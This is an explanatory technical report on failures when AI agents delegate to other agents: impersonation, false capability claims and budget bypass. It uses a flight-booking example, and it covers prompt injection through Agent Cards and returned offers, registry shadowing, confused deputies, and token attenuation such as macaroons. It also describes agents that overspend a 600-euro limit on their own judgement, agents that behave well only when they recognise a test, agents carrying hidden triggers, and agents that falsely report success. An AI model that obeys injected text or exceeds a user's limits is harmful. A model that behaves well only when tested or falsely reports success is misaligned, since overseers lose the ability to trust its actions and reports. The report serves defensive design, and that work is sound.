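# Impersonation, false capability claims and bypassed limits when AI agents delegate to other agents

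## How agents delegate to other agents, and where the three failures arise

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step towards a goal and carries it out through other software, for example by searching a database, sending an email or paying a bill. Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents. The orchestrator is the agent that receives the user's task and splits it up. A sub-agent is an agent that carries out one of the parts, and it may belong to the orchestrator's own organisation or to an unknown third party. A delegation chain is the whole sequence of handovers from the user, through one or more agents, to the service that finally acts.

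Delegation can fail in three ways when one agent hands a task to another. The receiving agent may not be who it claims to be (impersonation), may be unable to do what it claims (capability spoofing), or may exceed the limits that the user set (constraint bypass). Employers face similar problems with false references, padded CVs and misused company cards. The difference is that in many agent systems a language model chooses an unfamiliar agent based on text that the agent itself wrote, and no person reviews the choice.

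A system's exposure to these failures depends a good deal on who runs its agents. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) distinguish closed multi-agent systems, which have a single point of control, from open ones, where agents from different developers must register, find one another and cooperate. Impersonation and capability spoofing are mostly problems of open systems, because one team can usually read the code of every agent in a closed system but not in an open one. Constraint bypass is a problem in both, since an agent can overspend as easily within one company as across several.

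### A flight for at most 600 euros

Suppose a user tells the assistant on her phone to book a flight from Vienna to Lisbon for at most 600 euros. The assistant is the orchestrator. It cannot search fares or move money itself, so it finds a flight agent run by a travel firm and a payment agent run by a payments firm. The flight agent calls an airline's reservation system, and the payment agent calls the user's bank. Five organisations are now involved in the request, and quite possibly none of them can see the whole chain.

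Two open standards cover the links. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, governs how agents find each other and assign tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, governs how an agent connects to tools and data services. The same server often uses both, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The orchestrator would send the flight agent its task over A2A, and the flight agent might then query the reservation system over MCP.

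The example is not far-fetched. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, and Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it to shopping agents, with a separate protocol to authorise the payments. (The foundation hosts the A2A project, so it has an interest in a good adoption story.)

In an A2A exchange, the client sends a message, and the remote agent opens a task, reports its state and returns the finished product as an "artifact". Much of what they exchange is ordinary prose. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, contains a similar example. The client's message reads "Book me a flight", the remote agent sets the task to "input required" and asks where the flight should leave from and go to, and the client replies with two cities.

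### What each step takes on trust

**Discovery.** The orchestrator first needs the other agent's address. The A2A specification gives three ways to find it: a file at a fixed path on the provider's web domain, a registry, or an address that a developer has entered in advance. A registry is a directory where agents register so that other agents can find them. According to a draft from the IETF (2026), the body that standardises internet protocols, registries are useful because agents often have no fixed address, and trying every candidate in turn stops working beyond a single organisation's network. But A2A defines no standard interface for registries, as the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* acknowledges, and each registry's operator decides which agents to admit and what checks to make first.

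The timing of discovery also matters. Another draft, the IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), distinguishes discovery before a task, through configuration, from discovery during a task, when the agent sends a query after identifying a need. A developer who configured the flight agent last month at least chose it, but an orchestrator that queries a registry while the user waits relies on the registry and on whoever managed to get listed in it.

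**Reading the Agent Card.** The orchestrator finds an Agent Card at the address. This is a machine-readable file in which the publisher states the agent's name, network addresses, skills and login requirements. Version 1.0 defines fourteen fields, eight of them compulsory. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a free-text description and tags, and the publisher can add sample requests. The flight agent's card might list a skill called "fare search" with the description "finds the cheapest fare on any European airline".

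All of this is the publisher's own account. Software can check that a card has a version number and that its description is a string of characters, and can reject a card that fails, but these checks can't establish whether the agent really searches every European airline. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) notes that the specification offers no binding guidance on judging a card's trustworthiness beyond checking its format. A publisher may also sign the card, which protects it against tampering but doesn't show that its claims are true.

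The orchestrator then has to select an agent. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare points out that A2A doesn't define what skills mean. They are names, tags and examples, so the deployer must either write routing rules to match tasks to agents or have a language model do it. If a model does it, the orchestrator copies the card's free text into the model's context, the text it works from. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues place the trust boundary at this point, before anyone has called the flight agent.

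A program that parses an Agent Card reads the field it needs and ignores the rest. If the description contains the sentence "choose this agent and no other", it has no effect, because no code acts on it. But a language model receives the description, the user's request and the developer's instructions as one run of text, and its output depends on all of it. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from information. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. When the text is in material the model fetches from elsewhere, such as a web page or an Agent Card, researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Developers try to mark the difference, for instance by putting tags around outside text, but Wibowo and Polyzos consider prompt-level protection insufficient and call for checks outside the model.

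A card can also sway the choice without any hidden command. An unsupported accuracy figure or the phrase "industry-leading" may be enough to lead a model to favor one flight agent over another. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions will miss these claims because they contain no instructions.

**Handing over the task and the credentials.** Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. Delegation means letting another party use some of your rights on your behalf. In A2A, the client should check the server's certificate, which ties the connection to a domain name. The client reads the required login method from the card, obtains credentials separately and attaches them to every request. The server must authenticate each request, but the A2A specification leaves the authorisation rules to whoever builds the agent. The orchestrator therefore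 trusts that the domain belongs to the intended firm, and that the firm will use the passport number and the credentials only for this booking.

Those credentials are often bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, including a thief. They commonly come from OAuth, a family of web standards that let a user authorize one application to act on their account at another. In OAuth, "impersonation" refers to a narrower, legitimate practice. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a service A that calls a service C on behalf of a user B. Under impersonation, A receives a token that identifies only B, and C cannot distinguish A from B within the rights the token covers. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the token typically names both A and B.

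When the payment agent pays for the flight with an impersonation token, the bank's records show the user paying the airline. If the token names both parties, the records show the agent paying on her behalf, and the bank can refuse the agent a payment it would allow the user to make herself. Jones and colleagues let the server that issues tokens, and local policy, determine whether tokens naming both parties are available at all. They also allow that server to issue a token with narrower permissions for the next service down the chain (called attenuation in access control), but don't require it to.

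The 600-euro limit began as a few words in the user's request. A2A's core messages have no dedicated field for a budget, so the orchestrator passes the limit on in prose, or in a custom data field whose meaning both sides must have agreed on beforehand. In OAuth, each service defines what a token's scope means. Unless someone translates the limit into a form that the payment service or the bank can check, it remains only a request passed through a series of language models.

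Sometimes a sub-agent discovers partway through a task that it needs further approval. A2A lets it set the task to "authorisation required" and pass the request back to the orchestrator, which can pass it back further if it is working for another agent. The specification recommends sending the resulting credential directly to the agent that asked for it, because passing it down the chain exposes it to every agent on the way.

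The flight agent now queries the reservation system, and the orchestrator can't see the exchange. A2A is designed to keep a remote agent's tools, memory and internal plan private. This protects trade secrets and lets a firm rebuild its agent without disrupting its partners, but *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) observes that it also makes identity and capability claims hard to verify independently. The flight agent also has to trust that it has reached the right tool. *Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could register an MCP server as "mcp-github" to catch agents looking for "github-mcp". The reservation system and the bank act on a request if its token is valid, even if an outsider has tricked the token's holder into making the request. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

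**The returned result.** The flight agent sends back an offer at 580 euros and, after payment, a confirmation. It also sets the task's state to "completed", which doesn't prove that a seat exists. The orchestrator could check the booking reference with the airline, but the exchange doesn't require it to. The orchestrator's model also processes the offer as text, so the result is a second place where a prompt injection can enter. An injection here is arguably worse than one in the agent card, because the orchestrator is about to instruct the payment agent.

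### The three failures

Impersonation occurs when an agent, or someone posing as one, passes for another agent or person. In the example, an attacker copies the card of a well-known travel firm and changes only the network address, which Ghumare reports as "shadowing". The orchestrator then sends the user's passport details to the attacker instead of the travel firm. An impersonator can also pose as the orchestrator and send an order to the payment agent.

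Capability spoofing occurs when an agent claims skills that it lacks, exaggerates them, or hides functions that it has. In this case the travel firm and its card are genuine, but the agent claims to search every European airline when it sells tickets for only one, and it secretly keeps a copy of each passport. Li and colleagues formally define when an agent is hiding functions. Let $U_{decl}$ be the set of functions that the card declares and $U_{act}$ the set that the agent really has. The agent is "cloaked" if $U_{act} \setminus U_{decl}$ is not empty, meaning that it has at least one undeclared function. It makes a false claim if $U_{decl} \setminus U_{act}$ is not empty. This notation treats a skill as something an agent either has or lacks, so it doesn't easily describe an agent that finds the cheapest fare six times in ten.

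Terminology varies, and Wang and colleagues classify false reports of capabilities as identity forgery. The two are worth separating because proof of an agent's identity doesn't show that its claims about its capabilities are true. The orchestrator can be certain that it is talking to the travel firm and still be wrong about what the firm's agent does.

Constraint bypass occurs when an action exceeds the limits declared for the task. For example, the user sets a limit of 600 euros and the payment agent pays 740. An attacker may have caused this by adding a line to the flight offer saying that the user had raised her budget. The cause may also be a design gap, where the orchestrator forwarded the offer without the limit and the token allowed payments up to 2,000 euros. Or the agent may have chosen to exceed the limit because the last seat cost 740 euros and it predicted that the user would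 rather pay more than miss the trip. The result is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Filtering out malicious text, for instance, would not help if the orchestrator never passed on the limit.

Each of these failures can happen alone or lead to another. The attacker with the copied card receives the task and perhaps a bearer token with it. If the token permits more than the booking requires, impersonation has led to constraint bypass. An agent that wins the job through an inflated skill description writes the offer that the orchestrator's model reads next, and can put an injected instruction there. If the payment agent holds an OAuth impersonation token and uses it for a purchase the user never requested, the bank sees only the user. An arrangement that everyone had approved then results in impersonation in the ordinary, deceptive sense.

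### What different kinds of evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence about these failures establish different things. A theoretical proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built, but doesn't show how often failures occur. Analysis of specifications and code shows what a protocol permits or leaves unchecked. For example, anyone can read the A2A specification and confirm that it makes signatures on cards optional, but this doesn't show whether a particular travel firm signs its card.

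In controlled experiments, researchers build a small delegation chain, attack it and report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack met the study's own criterion of success. That criterion is worth checking in each study. In the card-spoofing test of Li and colleagues, the agent under test faces one genuine card and ten altered copies, and the attack counts as successful unless the agent accepts the genuine card and rejects all ten copies. An agent that accepts the genuine card and detects each fake 90% of the time would still fail most trials. These experiments are useful for showing that an attack works and for comparing systems under the same conditions, but they are a poor guide to how often the attack happens in the real world.

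Observation of deployed systems is limited to what outsiders can see. Researchers can collect the Agent Cards that firms publish openly, but they will miss agents on a company's internal network, and an impersonation that fooled everybody leaves no incident report. A test of a defence is informative only if it measures both the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless cases wrongly blocked. A checkpoint that rejected every flight-booking agent would catch every fake, but it would also block the real ones and leave the user unable to book a flight.

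## What access-control theory says about passing on authority

The confused deputy problem is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how, about eleven years earlier, a compiler destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A compiler translates a programmer's code into a form that a machine can run. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX, and customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. To learn which language features people used, Tymshare's engineers also made the compiler write statistics to a file in SYSX, so they gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

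The billing file, BILL, was in the same directory. One customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them all. The compiler could have refused file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused only the SYSX directory, but that name didn't exist when the engineers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to the directory might want output there. A check for BILL would have missed the other sensitive files. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler permission to write the statistics.

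The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and couldn't specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two. But some applications needed more than two sources of authority, and the change didn't help with authority over anything but files.

The payment agent in the flight example is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds a credential for the user's bank account and reads an offer that the flight agent wrote. Suppose the offer contains an injected instruction to pay an attacker's account. If the payment agent follows the instruction, it sends the request with the user's credential, the bank accepts the credential as valid, and the money goes to the attacker, who never had access to the user's account.

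If anything, the agent's position is worse than the compiler's, because injected text can choose the action as well as what it acts on. The compiler's customer supplied a file name in a slot meant for file names, and so could choose only where the output went. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy.

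### Ambient authority

A program has ambient authority if the system checks each of its requests against all the permissions it holds, without the program having to select which one to use. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller et al., 2003) argues that no system can prevent confused deputies while programs have ambient authority. A developer recreates the situation at Tymshare by giving an agent standing keys to a mailbox, a calendar and a bank account, and letting every tool call use any of them.

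Hardy's solution was a token that both identifies an object and grants permission to use it. Security researchers call this a capability, but "authority token" avoids confusion with the skills an agent advertises. The compiler would hold a token for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the debugging output. A customer with no token for BILL could still type its name, but that would not open the file.

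In the same way, the orchestrator could give the payment agent a token for paying one particular airline from the user's account. Injected text can name another payee, but it can't supply a token for paying them. This removes the form of the problem in which an attacker names something they have no right to use.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks*, proved that authority tokens cannot prevent all confused deputy attacks, and worked out restrictions on programs under which they can. In a compiler, a programmer decides once which line of code uses which token, whereas an agent's model may choose among tokens after reading the attacker's text. If the payment agent holds tokens for two customers' accounts, an injection could lead it to use a genuine token to charge the wrong customer.

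### The attenuation rule

Authority tokens still leave open how much authority an agent should pass on. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) gives the example of an orchestrator that summarises a confidential contract and delegates the formatting to a worker agent. A clause in the contract tells the worker to send confidential terms to an outside address. The terms leak if the worker can reach that address. The damage spreads if the worker can give another agent more access than it has itself, and continues if the worker's token still works after the user cancels the task. The paper attributes these failures to handovers that give the worker more authority than the formatting requires and leave it in force for too long.

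Attenuation means that authority can only narrow as agents pass it on. Let $A_0$ be the set of actions that the user authorises, and let $A_i$ be the set that the $i$-th agent in the chain may perform. The rule is

$$A_{i+1} \subseteq A_i \quad \text{at every hop } i.$$

It follows that $A_n \subseteq A_{n-1} \subseteq \dots \subseteq A_0$, so the last agent can do only what the user authorised, however long the chain is. The rule is simple enough to test with a model checker, a program that searches a protocol's possible states for violations.

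Nobody can list every permitted action, so real systems describe the set of permitted actions by its limits. In *DelegateGuard*, a grant specifies a purpose, a set of data labels, a set of operations, a set of destinations and a number of further handovers. An agent can create a new grant only if the new purpose falls within the purpose of the agent's own grant, each new set is a subset of the corresponding set in that grant, and the new grant allows fewer further handovers.

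*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) adds rules for numerical limits. If the parent token has a ceiling of 600 euros, the child token may have a ceiling of 580 but not 700. The child also can't leave the ceiling out, because a missing ceiling means no limit. This is an easy mistake to make, since a token with fewer conditions looks as if it grants less authority. For similar reasons, a service must refuse an action if it doesn't recognise the type of limit that applies.

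The rule also has to hold when an agent uses its authority. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that checks every hop's signature, narrowing and revocation status each time it verifies a chain, without relying on earlier results. The Five-Plane architecture instead limits an agent to the authority that every party in its chain holds. If the payments firm normally lets its agent move up to 10,000 euros and the user allows up to 600, the agent can move up to 600 on this job.

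### Macaroons: enforcing the rule with chained hashes

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) showed how a service can enforce attenuation without taking part in each handover. A macaroon is a token that carries a list of conditions, called caveats. Any holder can add a caveat before passing the macaroon on, but no later holder can remove it.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a keyed hash function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short string of fixed length. Only someone with the key can compute the string, and nobody can work out the key from it. Each step's output becomes the key for the next step.

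Suppose the user's bank issues the orchestrator a macaroon for payments from her account. The bank picks a random identifier $n$ and computes a signature using a key $K$ that only the bank knows:

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, n)$$

The orchestrator receives $n$ and $s_0$.

**First hop.** The orchestrator adds the caveat $c_1$, "amount at most 600 euros", and hashes it with the old signature as the key:

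$$s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_1)$$

It sends $n$, $c_1$ and $s_1$ to the payment agent, but not $s_0$.

**Second hop.** The payment agent uses another firm's transfer agent to move the money. It adds the caveat $c_2$, "payee is the airline", and computes

$$s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$$

The transfer agent receives $n$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $s_2$, and submits them to the bank with a payment of 580 euros. The bank uses $K$ to recompute $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ in turn and finds that its $s_2$ matches the one submitted. It then checks both caveats against the request and makes the payment. If the transfer agent had asked for 740 euros, the signature would still have matched, but $c_1$ would have been false and the bank would have refused.

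Suppose an attacker has taken over the transfer agent and wants the 740 euros. The attacker deletes $c_1$ and submits only $n$, $c_2$ and $s_2$. The bank computes $\mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_2)$, which does not match $s_2$, and rejects the request. A correct signature for the shortened list requires $s_0$, which the orchestrator never sent. Changing "600" to "800" fails for the same reason. The attacker can add a new caveat, "amount at most 2,000 euros", but this achieves nothing because every caveat must hold.

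The protection works only against later holders. The payment agent still has $s_1$, so it can drop the caveat it added and pay someone other than the airline, up to 600 euros. The orchestrator still has $s_0$ and can make a payment with no limit. A user who wants protection from her orchestrator therefore needs the bank to add the 600-euro caveat before the orchestrator receives the macaroon.

A caveat can also require evidence from a third party, such as a separate app confirming that the user has approved the purchase. This caveat contains a fresh key, encrypted once for the app and once for the bank. The app checks the user's approval and uses the key to create a second macaroon, which may be valid for only a few seconds. The agent submits both macaroons, and the bank can verify the second one even if the bank and the app have no relationship.

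Macaroons need little computing power or code. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for a keyed hash, compared with 458 for a public-key signature. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which checks agents' calls with macaroon-style tokens, is about 160 lines of Python.

The main weakness of macaroons for chains that cross company boundaries is that checking one requires $K$, and anyone who has $K$ can write new ones, so only the bank can safely hold it. Public-key signatures avoid this, because anyone can check a signature without being able to forge one. Asor proposes chains of signed tokens that any service can verify with the root issuer's public key, as does Niyikiza (2026) in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*. In Asor's version, each token contains a hash of its parent, so nobody can attach it to a different,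 broader parent. Both are individual drafts rather than agreed standards.

Neil Madden pointed out on the OAuth mailing list that adding a caveat to a macaroon removes the previous key, whereas a signed chain leaves every parent token valid. A sub-agent that receives the whole chain might therefore try to use the orchestrator's broader token. Niyikiza (2026) replied that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because an orchestrator often gives narrow tokens to several sub-agents while it keeps working. The proposed safeguard is to tie every token to its holder's private key.

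### What OAuth Token Exchange records

OAuth Token Exchange can record a delegation chain, but it doesn't enforce the subset rule. A service requesting a new token sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the party it is working for. It can also send an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. If a developer leaves out this optional token, the server can only issue an impersonation token, and the agent may not appear in the bank's records.

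If the server issues a token that names both parties, an "act" field identifies the current actor, with earlier actors nested inside it. In the flight example, the subject would be the user and the current actor would be the transfer agent. The payment agent would appear one level down, and the orchestrator below that. Another field, "may_act", can identify in advance who may act for the user, and the server can check it before issuing a token.

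Under Jones and colleagues' standard, the receiving service must base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only", so a bank that spots a known fraudulent agent among them can record the fact but can't refuse access on that basis.

The standard suggests limits on scope and lifetime but leaves narrowing optional, so the bank can't tell from the token whether the authorisation server applied the subset rule. An exchange also doesn't create a tight link between the old token and the new one. If the user cancels the original, the payment agent's new token may keep working until it expires, unless the deployment has its own way to pass on the cancellation.

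*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes what this means over several hops. Agent A obtains a token to call B, B exchanges it to call C, and C exchanges it to call D. Every exchange can be valid, yet the standard has no common rules for extending or checking the record of the path. The draft supplies such rules and lets each actor sign its own step. This would give the bank good evidence of who took part, but that is not evidence that each agent received no more authority than the one before.

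### Binding a token to its holder

Macaroons and ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it within its limits. A sender-constrained token works only for a party that can prove it holds a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to constrain OAuth tokens like this.

The client first creates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks for a token, it includes the public key and a statement signed with the private key, and the authorisation server ties the token to that public key. The client then signs a new proof for every request, covering the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The receiving service checks that the key in the proof is the one tied to the token. Someone who copies the token from a log or an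 intercepted message can't use it, because they can't produce the proof without the private key.

The basic proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which would normally contain a payment's amount and payee. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to protect the body. They exclude attacks by malicious code running inside the legitimate client, because that code can use the private key, and they see no feasible defence at this level except keeping the code out. An agent that follows injected text poses the same problem. The attacker doesn't need to steal the payment agent's token, because the agent will sign the attacker's request with the correct key.

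### What the theory guarantees

These mechanisms limit the damage that a hijacked agent can do. With both caveats in place, the transfer agent can't make a payment above 600 euros or pay anyone but the airline. Unlike instructions in a prompt, these limits hold even if the model fails to recognise or resist an injection. However, they hold only if every action passes through a service or gateway that checks the token. If the agent can also reach the bank by another route, the caveats don't restrict what it does there.

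The ceiling also depends on the first grant being correct. Someone has to turn "at most 600 euros" into a condition that software can check, and attenuation can't repair a mistake in that condition. Tran-Truong and colleagues replayed 45 scripted attacks against their system with different initial grants. None succeeded when the grant contained only what the task needed. When they added one unnecessary outside destination "for convenience", 30 succeeded, although the enforcement code was the same. The number depends on how they built the attacks, but an overly broad first grant can weaken any system that relies on attenuation.

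An agent can still do harm within the scope it was granted, even when the grant is right. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this for any system that decides on the basis of the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain, and ignores the content and volume of what an agent sends. If such a system allows an agent to post a harmless comment where outsiders can read it, it must also allow the agent to post a secret there, because its inputs stay the same when only the content changes. They propose combining authority tokens with a separate check on content. The flight example has a milder form of this problem, since a token for paying the airline up to 600 euros also works for a ticket on the wrong day.

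Actions that are permitted individually can also combine into something the user didn't authorize. The bank checks a macaroon's caveats against each request separately, so two payments of 580 euros both pass, for a total of 1,160. The bank could keep a running total for each token, but that requires records outside the token. Splitting the task among agents makes the total even harder to limit. If the orchestrator gives ten agents a 600-euro token each, every token obeys the subset rule, but a single payment by each agent can cost the user 6,000 euros. Asor acknowledges that the draft's token format doesn't limit how many agents a parent can delegate to, and leaves this to whoever issues the tokens. Different kinds of action can also combine. For example, an agent with permission to read the user's calendar and to email the travel firm can send the firm her calendar.

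Finally, the subset rule compares the authority of two agents but doesn't check whether the chosen agent is suitable. An orchestrator can issue a narrow token to a flight agent that falsely claims to search every European airline, and that agent can still prove that it holds the right key. *AGENTCAP* also requires an explicit rule on which types of agent may delegate to which. That could stop a flight agent from handing work to a payroll agent, but it wouldn't exclude a flight agent that lies about its coverage, because the rule covers only the agent's type.

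## Why capability claims are hard to verify, and the proposed remedies

The travel firm knows roughly how well its flight agent works, but the orchestrator has only the Agent Card, and a weak agent can publish the same card as a strong one.

Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale drops, and the price drops with it. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) argues that the same thing will happen in open networks of agents.

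### Hidden quality and the market for lemons

Mittal's model has two types of provider. A high-quality provider's agent completes a task correctly with probability $r_H$, and a low-quality provider's agent does so with a lower probability $r_L$. A share $\lambda$ of providers are high-quality, and each provider knows its own type. A caller that can't tell them apart expects a reliability of

$$\rho = \lambda r_H + (1-\lambda) r_L.$$

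Let $B(\rho)$ be what a provider earns, in fees or extra work, when callers expect reliability $\rho$. It rises with $\rho$, so a low-quality provider that passes as a high-quality one gains $g = B(r_H) - B(r_L)$. The model also assumes that any provider can publish any claim for free, nobody verifies claims, providers maximise expected profit, and callers draw rational conclusions from what they see.

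Under these assumptions, claims carry no information. If one description led callers to expect more than another, every provider would adopt it, because switching is free, and the difference would disappear. Callers therefore treat every provider as average. A provider that could pay to become high-quality would earn $B(\rho)$ whether or not it paid, so it wouldn't pay, and the whole market would fall to $r_L$. High-quality providers with better opportunities elsewhere would leave.

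A test can reverse this if it is harder for bad providers to pass. Let passing cost a high-quality provider $c_H$ and a low-quality one $c_H + c$. Mittal proves that the two types separate if and only if

$$c_H \le g \quad \text{and} \quad c_H + c > g.$$

For example, if a good rating is worth 6 euros a booking, an honest provider must be able to earn it for 6 euros or less, and faking it must cost more.

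Mittal illustrates the results with a simulation in which providers repeatedly decide whether to invest in quality and what to claim. Good agents are right 92% of the time and bad ones 55%, and half the providers start out good. Without verification, almost none are still good after a few rounds. When the extra cost of faking the test is 1.5 times the gain from overclaiming, 58% end up good. The simulation contains no language models and Mittal chose all the parameters, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a real registry.

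Two of the assumptions are especially important. One is that providers know the quality of their own agents, which fits poorly with the paper's main example. There, an agent summarises a contract's indemnification clauses incorrectly and reports success because it didn't detect the error. A firm that has never measured its agent's quality isn't choosing to overclaim, so raising the cost of overclaiming won't deter it, although a test could still reveal the agent's poor quality.

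The other assumption is that callers learn nothing from experience. Mittal relaxes this later. If callers catch an overclaiming provider with probability $d$ in each period, and the provider values next period's income at $\delta$ times this period's, its expected loss from overclaiming is roughly $\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,d\,g$. With $\delta = 0.95$, this exceeds the gain $g$ once $d$ is above about 5%. So reputation alone might keep a patient provider honest, but it doesn't deter one that can register again under a new name. The collapse is probably best read as the worst case for a registry with free claims and disposable identities.

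### Three ways to screen an agent

Mittal proposes three screening tools. One is a signed descriptor, in which the provider replaces a bare claim with a measured one. For example, instead of claiming that its agent "summarises indemnification clauses", a provider would state that the agent is correct about 91% of the time on a named benchmark of a given size and date. The provider would add that accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), and that the figures apply to version 3.2 for thirty days. Providers can invent figures as easily as they can make unmeasured claims, so the evidence behind the figures is the important part.

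In third-party attestation, an independent body tests the agent and signs the result, so callers do not have to repeat the test. In a challenge, the caller sends the agent a task whose answer the caller already knows.

With attestation, the caller has to trust the attester instead of the travel firm, and the travel firm may be paying the attester. Relying on an attester is a real risk, since attackers have compromised some of the certificate authorities that vouch for the identity of websites.

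Mittal replies that an attester should publish a repeatable test along with its verdict. The attester would name the benchmark and the random seed and put a signed transcript in a public log, so that anyone could rerun the test and expose a fabricated result. Attesters could also post a bond that they forfeit to a harmed caller, and callers could give less weight to attesters whose ratings are repeatedly too high. A caller that trusts no attester can still set its own challenges, so a corrupt attester makes screening harder but not impossible.

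Mittal concedes several limits. A provider and an attester can profit from colluding until callers have seen enough bad results. Rerunning tests costs money. A public log exposes invented results, but not a selection of test questions that favors the agent. If nobody can repeat the test, the caller must again trust the attester. Fare search is arguably such a case, because prices change constantly.

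### How many challenges are enough?

Much of this reply rests on the caller's own challenges. Suppose an agent fails a share $p$ of tasks at random, and a caller sets it $n$ independent challenges. The agent passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of catching it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of tasks failed | 5 challenges | 30 challenges | 300 challenges | Challenges for a 95% chance |
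|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 41.0% | 95.8% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 26.0% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 25.9% | 2,995 |

If an agent has a small probability $p$ of failing each challenge, a 95% chance of catching it takes about $3/p$ challenges, so an agent that fails rarely takes many more challenges to catch than one that fails often.

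Rearranging the formula shows that if an agent passes all $n$ challenges, the caller can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is 9.5% after 30 challenges and 1% after 300. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) derives a bound of the same form for replay checks, in which a verifier reruns an agent's recorded inputs to see whether the agent used the model it declared.

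A pass mark works better than rejecting an agent after a single failure, because good agents make mistakes too. An agent that is right 92% of the time would have a 91% chance of failing at least one of 29 challenges. With 20 challenges and a pass mark of 15, the good agents in Mittal's simulation would pass 99.6% of the time and the bad ones 5.5%.

All of this assumes that an agent fails challenges as often as it fails real tasks. Suppose the flight agent usually works perfectly, but when the passenger is on an attacker's list, it copies her passport. If one booking in a million matches the list, 1,000 realistic challenges have about a 0.1% chance of including a match. If the trigger is a code that only the attacker knows, no number of challenges will help.

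The formula fails in a similar way when an agent recognises tests. Suppose the agent gives bad results on half its real tasks but mistakes a challenge for a real task only 2% of the time. Its failure rate on challenges is then $0.5 \times 0.02 = 1\%$, and five challenges catch it 4.9% of the time instead of 96.9%. Tests may not be hard to recognise, since a new caller asking about a route with a well-known answer looks like a tester. A provider could also use an expensive model for new callers and a cheap one for everyone else.

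In Mittal's terms, the extra cost $c$ is zero for a competent agent with a hidden trigger, because it passes the test as easily as an honest one. The two conditions for separation then can't both hold, so screening fails.

### What signatures, hashes, transcripts and proofs bind

Several proposals back capability claims with cryptography, but they establish different things. A signature shows who signed a statement, not whether it is true. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file, links a certificate to one exact list of skills or one version of a model. A test transcript links a result to the tasks that produced it. A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property on every input the proof covers.

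In much of this work, a "skill" is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads, not just an entry on an Agent Card. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) argues that software should treat every skill as untrusted code until someone has verified it, even if it has a valid signature. Metere proposes four verification levels, which determine when a person must approve an irreversible action such as a payment.

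| Level | What supports it | When a person may have to approve an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Always |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its declared permissions | Only outside those permissions |
| Tested | As above, and the skill has passed a test with agents that try to do damage | As above, and the system ends the session if its log doesn't match what happened |
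| Formal | A machine-checked proof that the skill stays within its declared permissions | As for "tested" |

Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration. Even if that level were achieved, a proof would show that a fare-search skill makes no unauthorised payments, but not that it finds the cheapest fare.

To reach the "tested" level, a skill must pass a test that compares the log with what actually happened to a set of files. Agents whose instructions push them towards destructive actions work on the files. The skill passes if every change matches an approved action in the log and every action logged as done matches a change.

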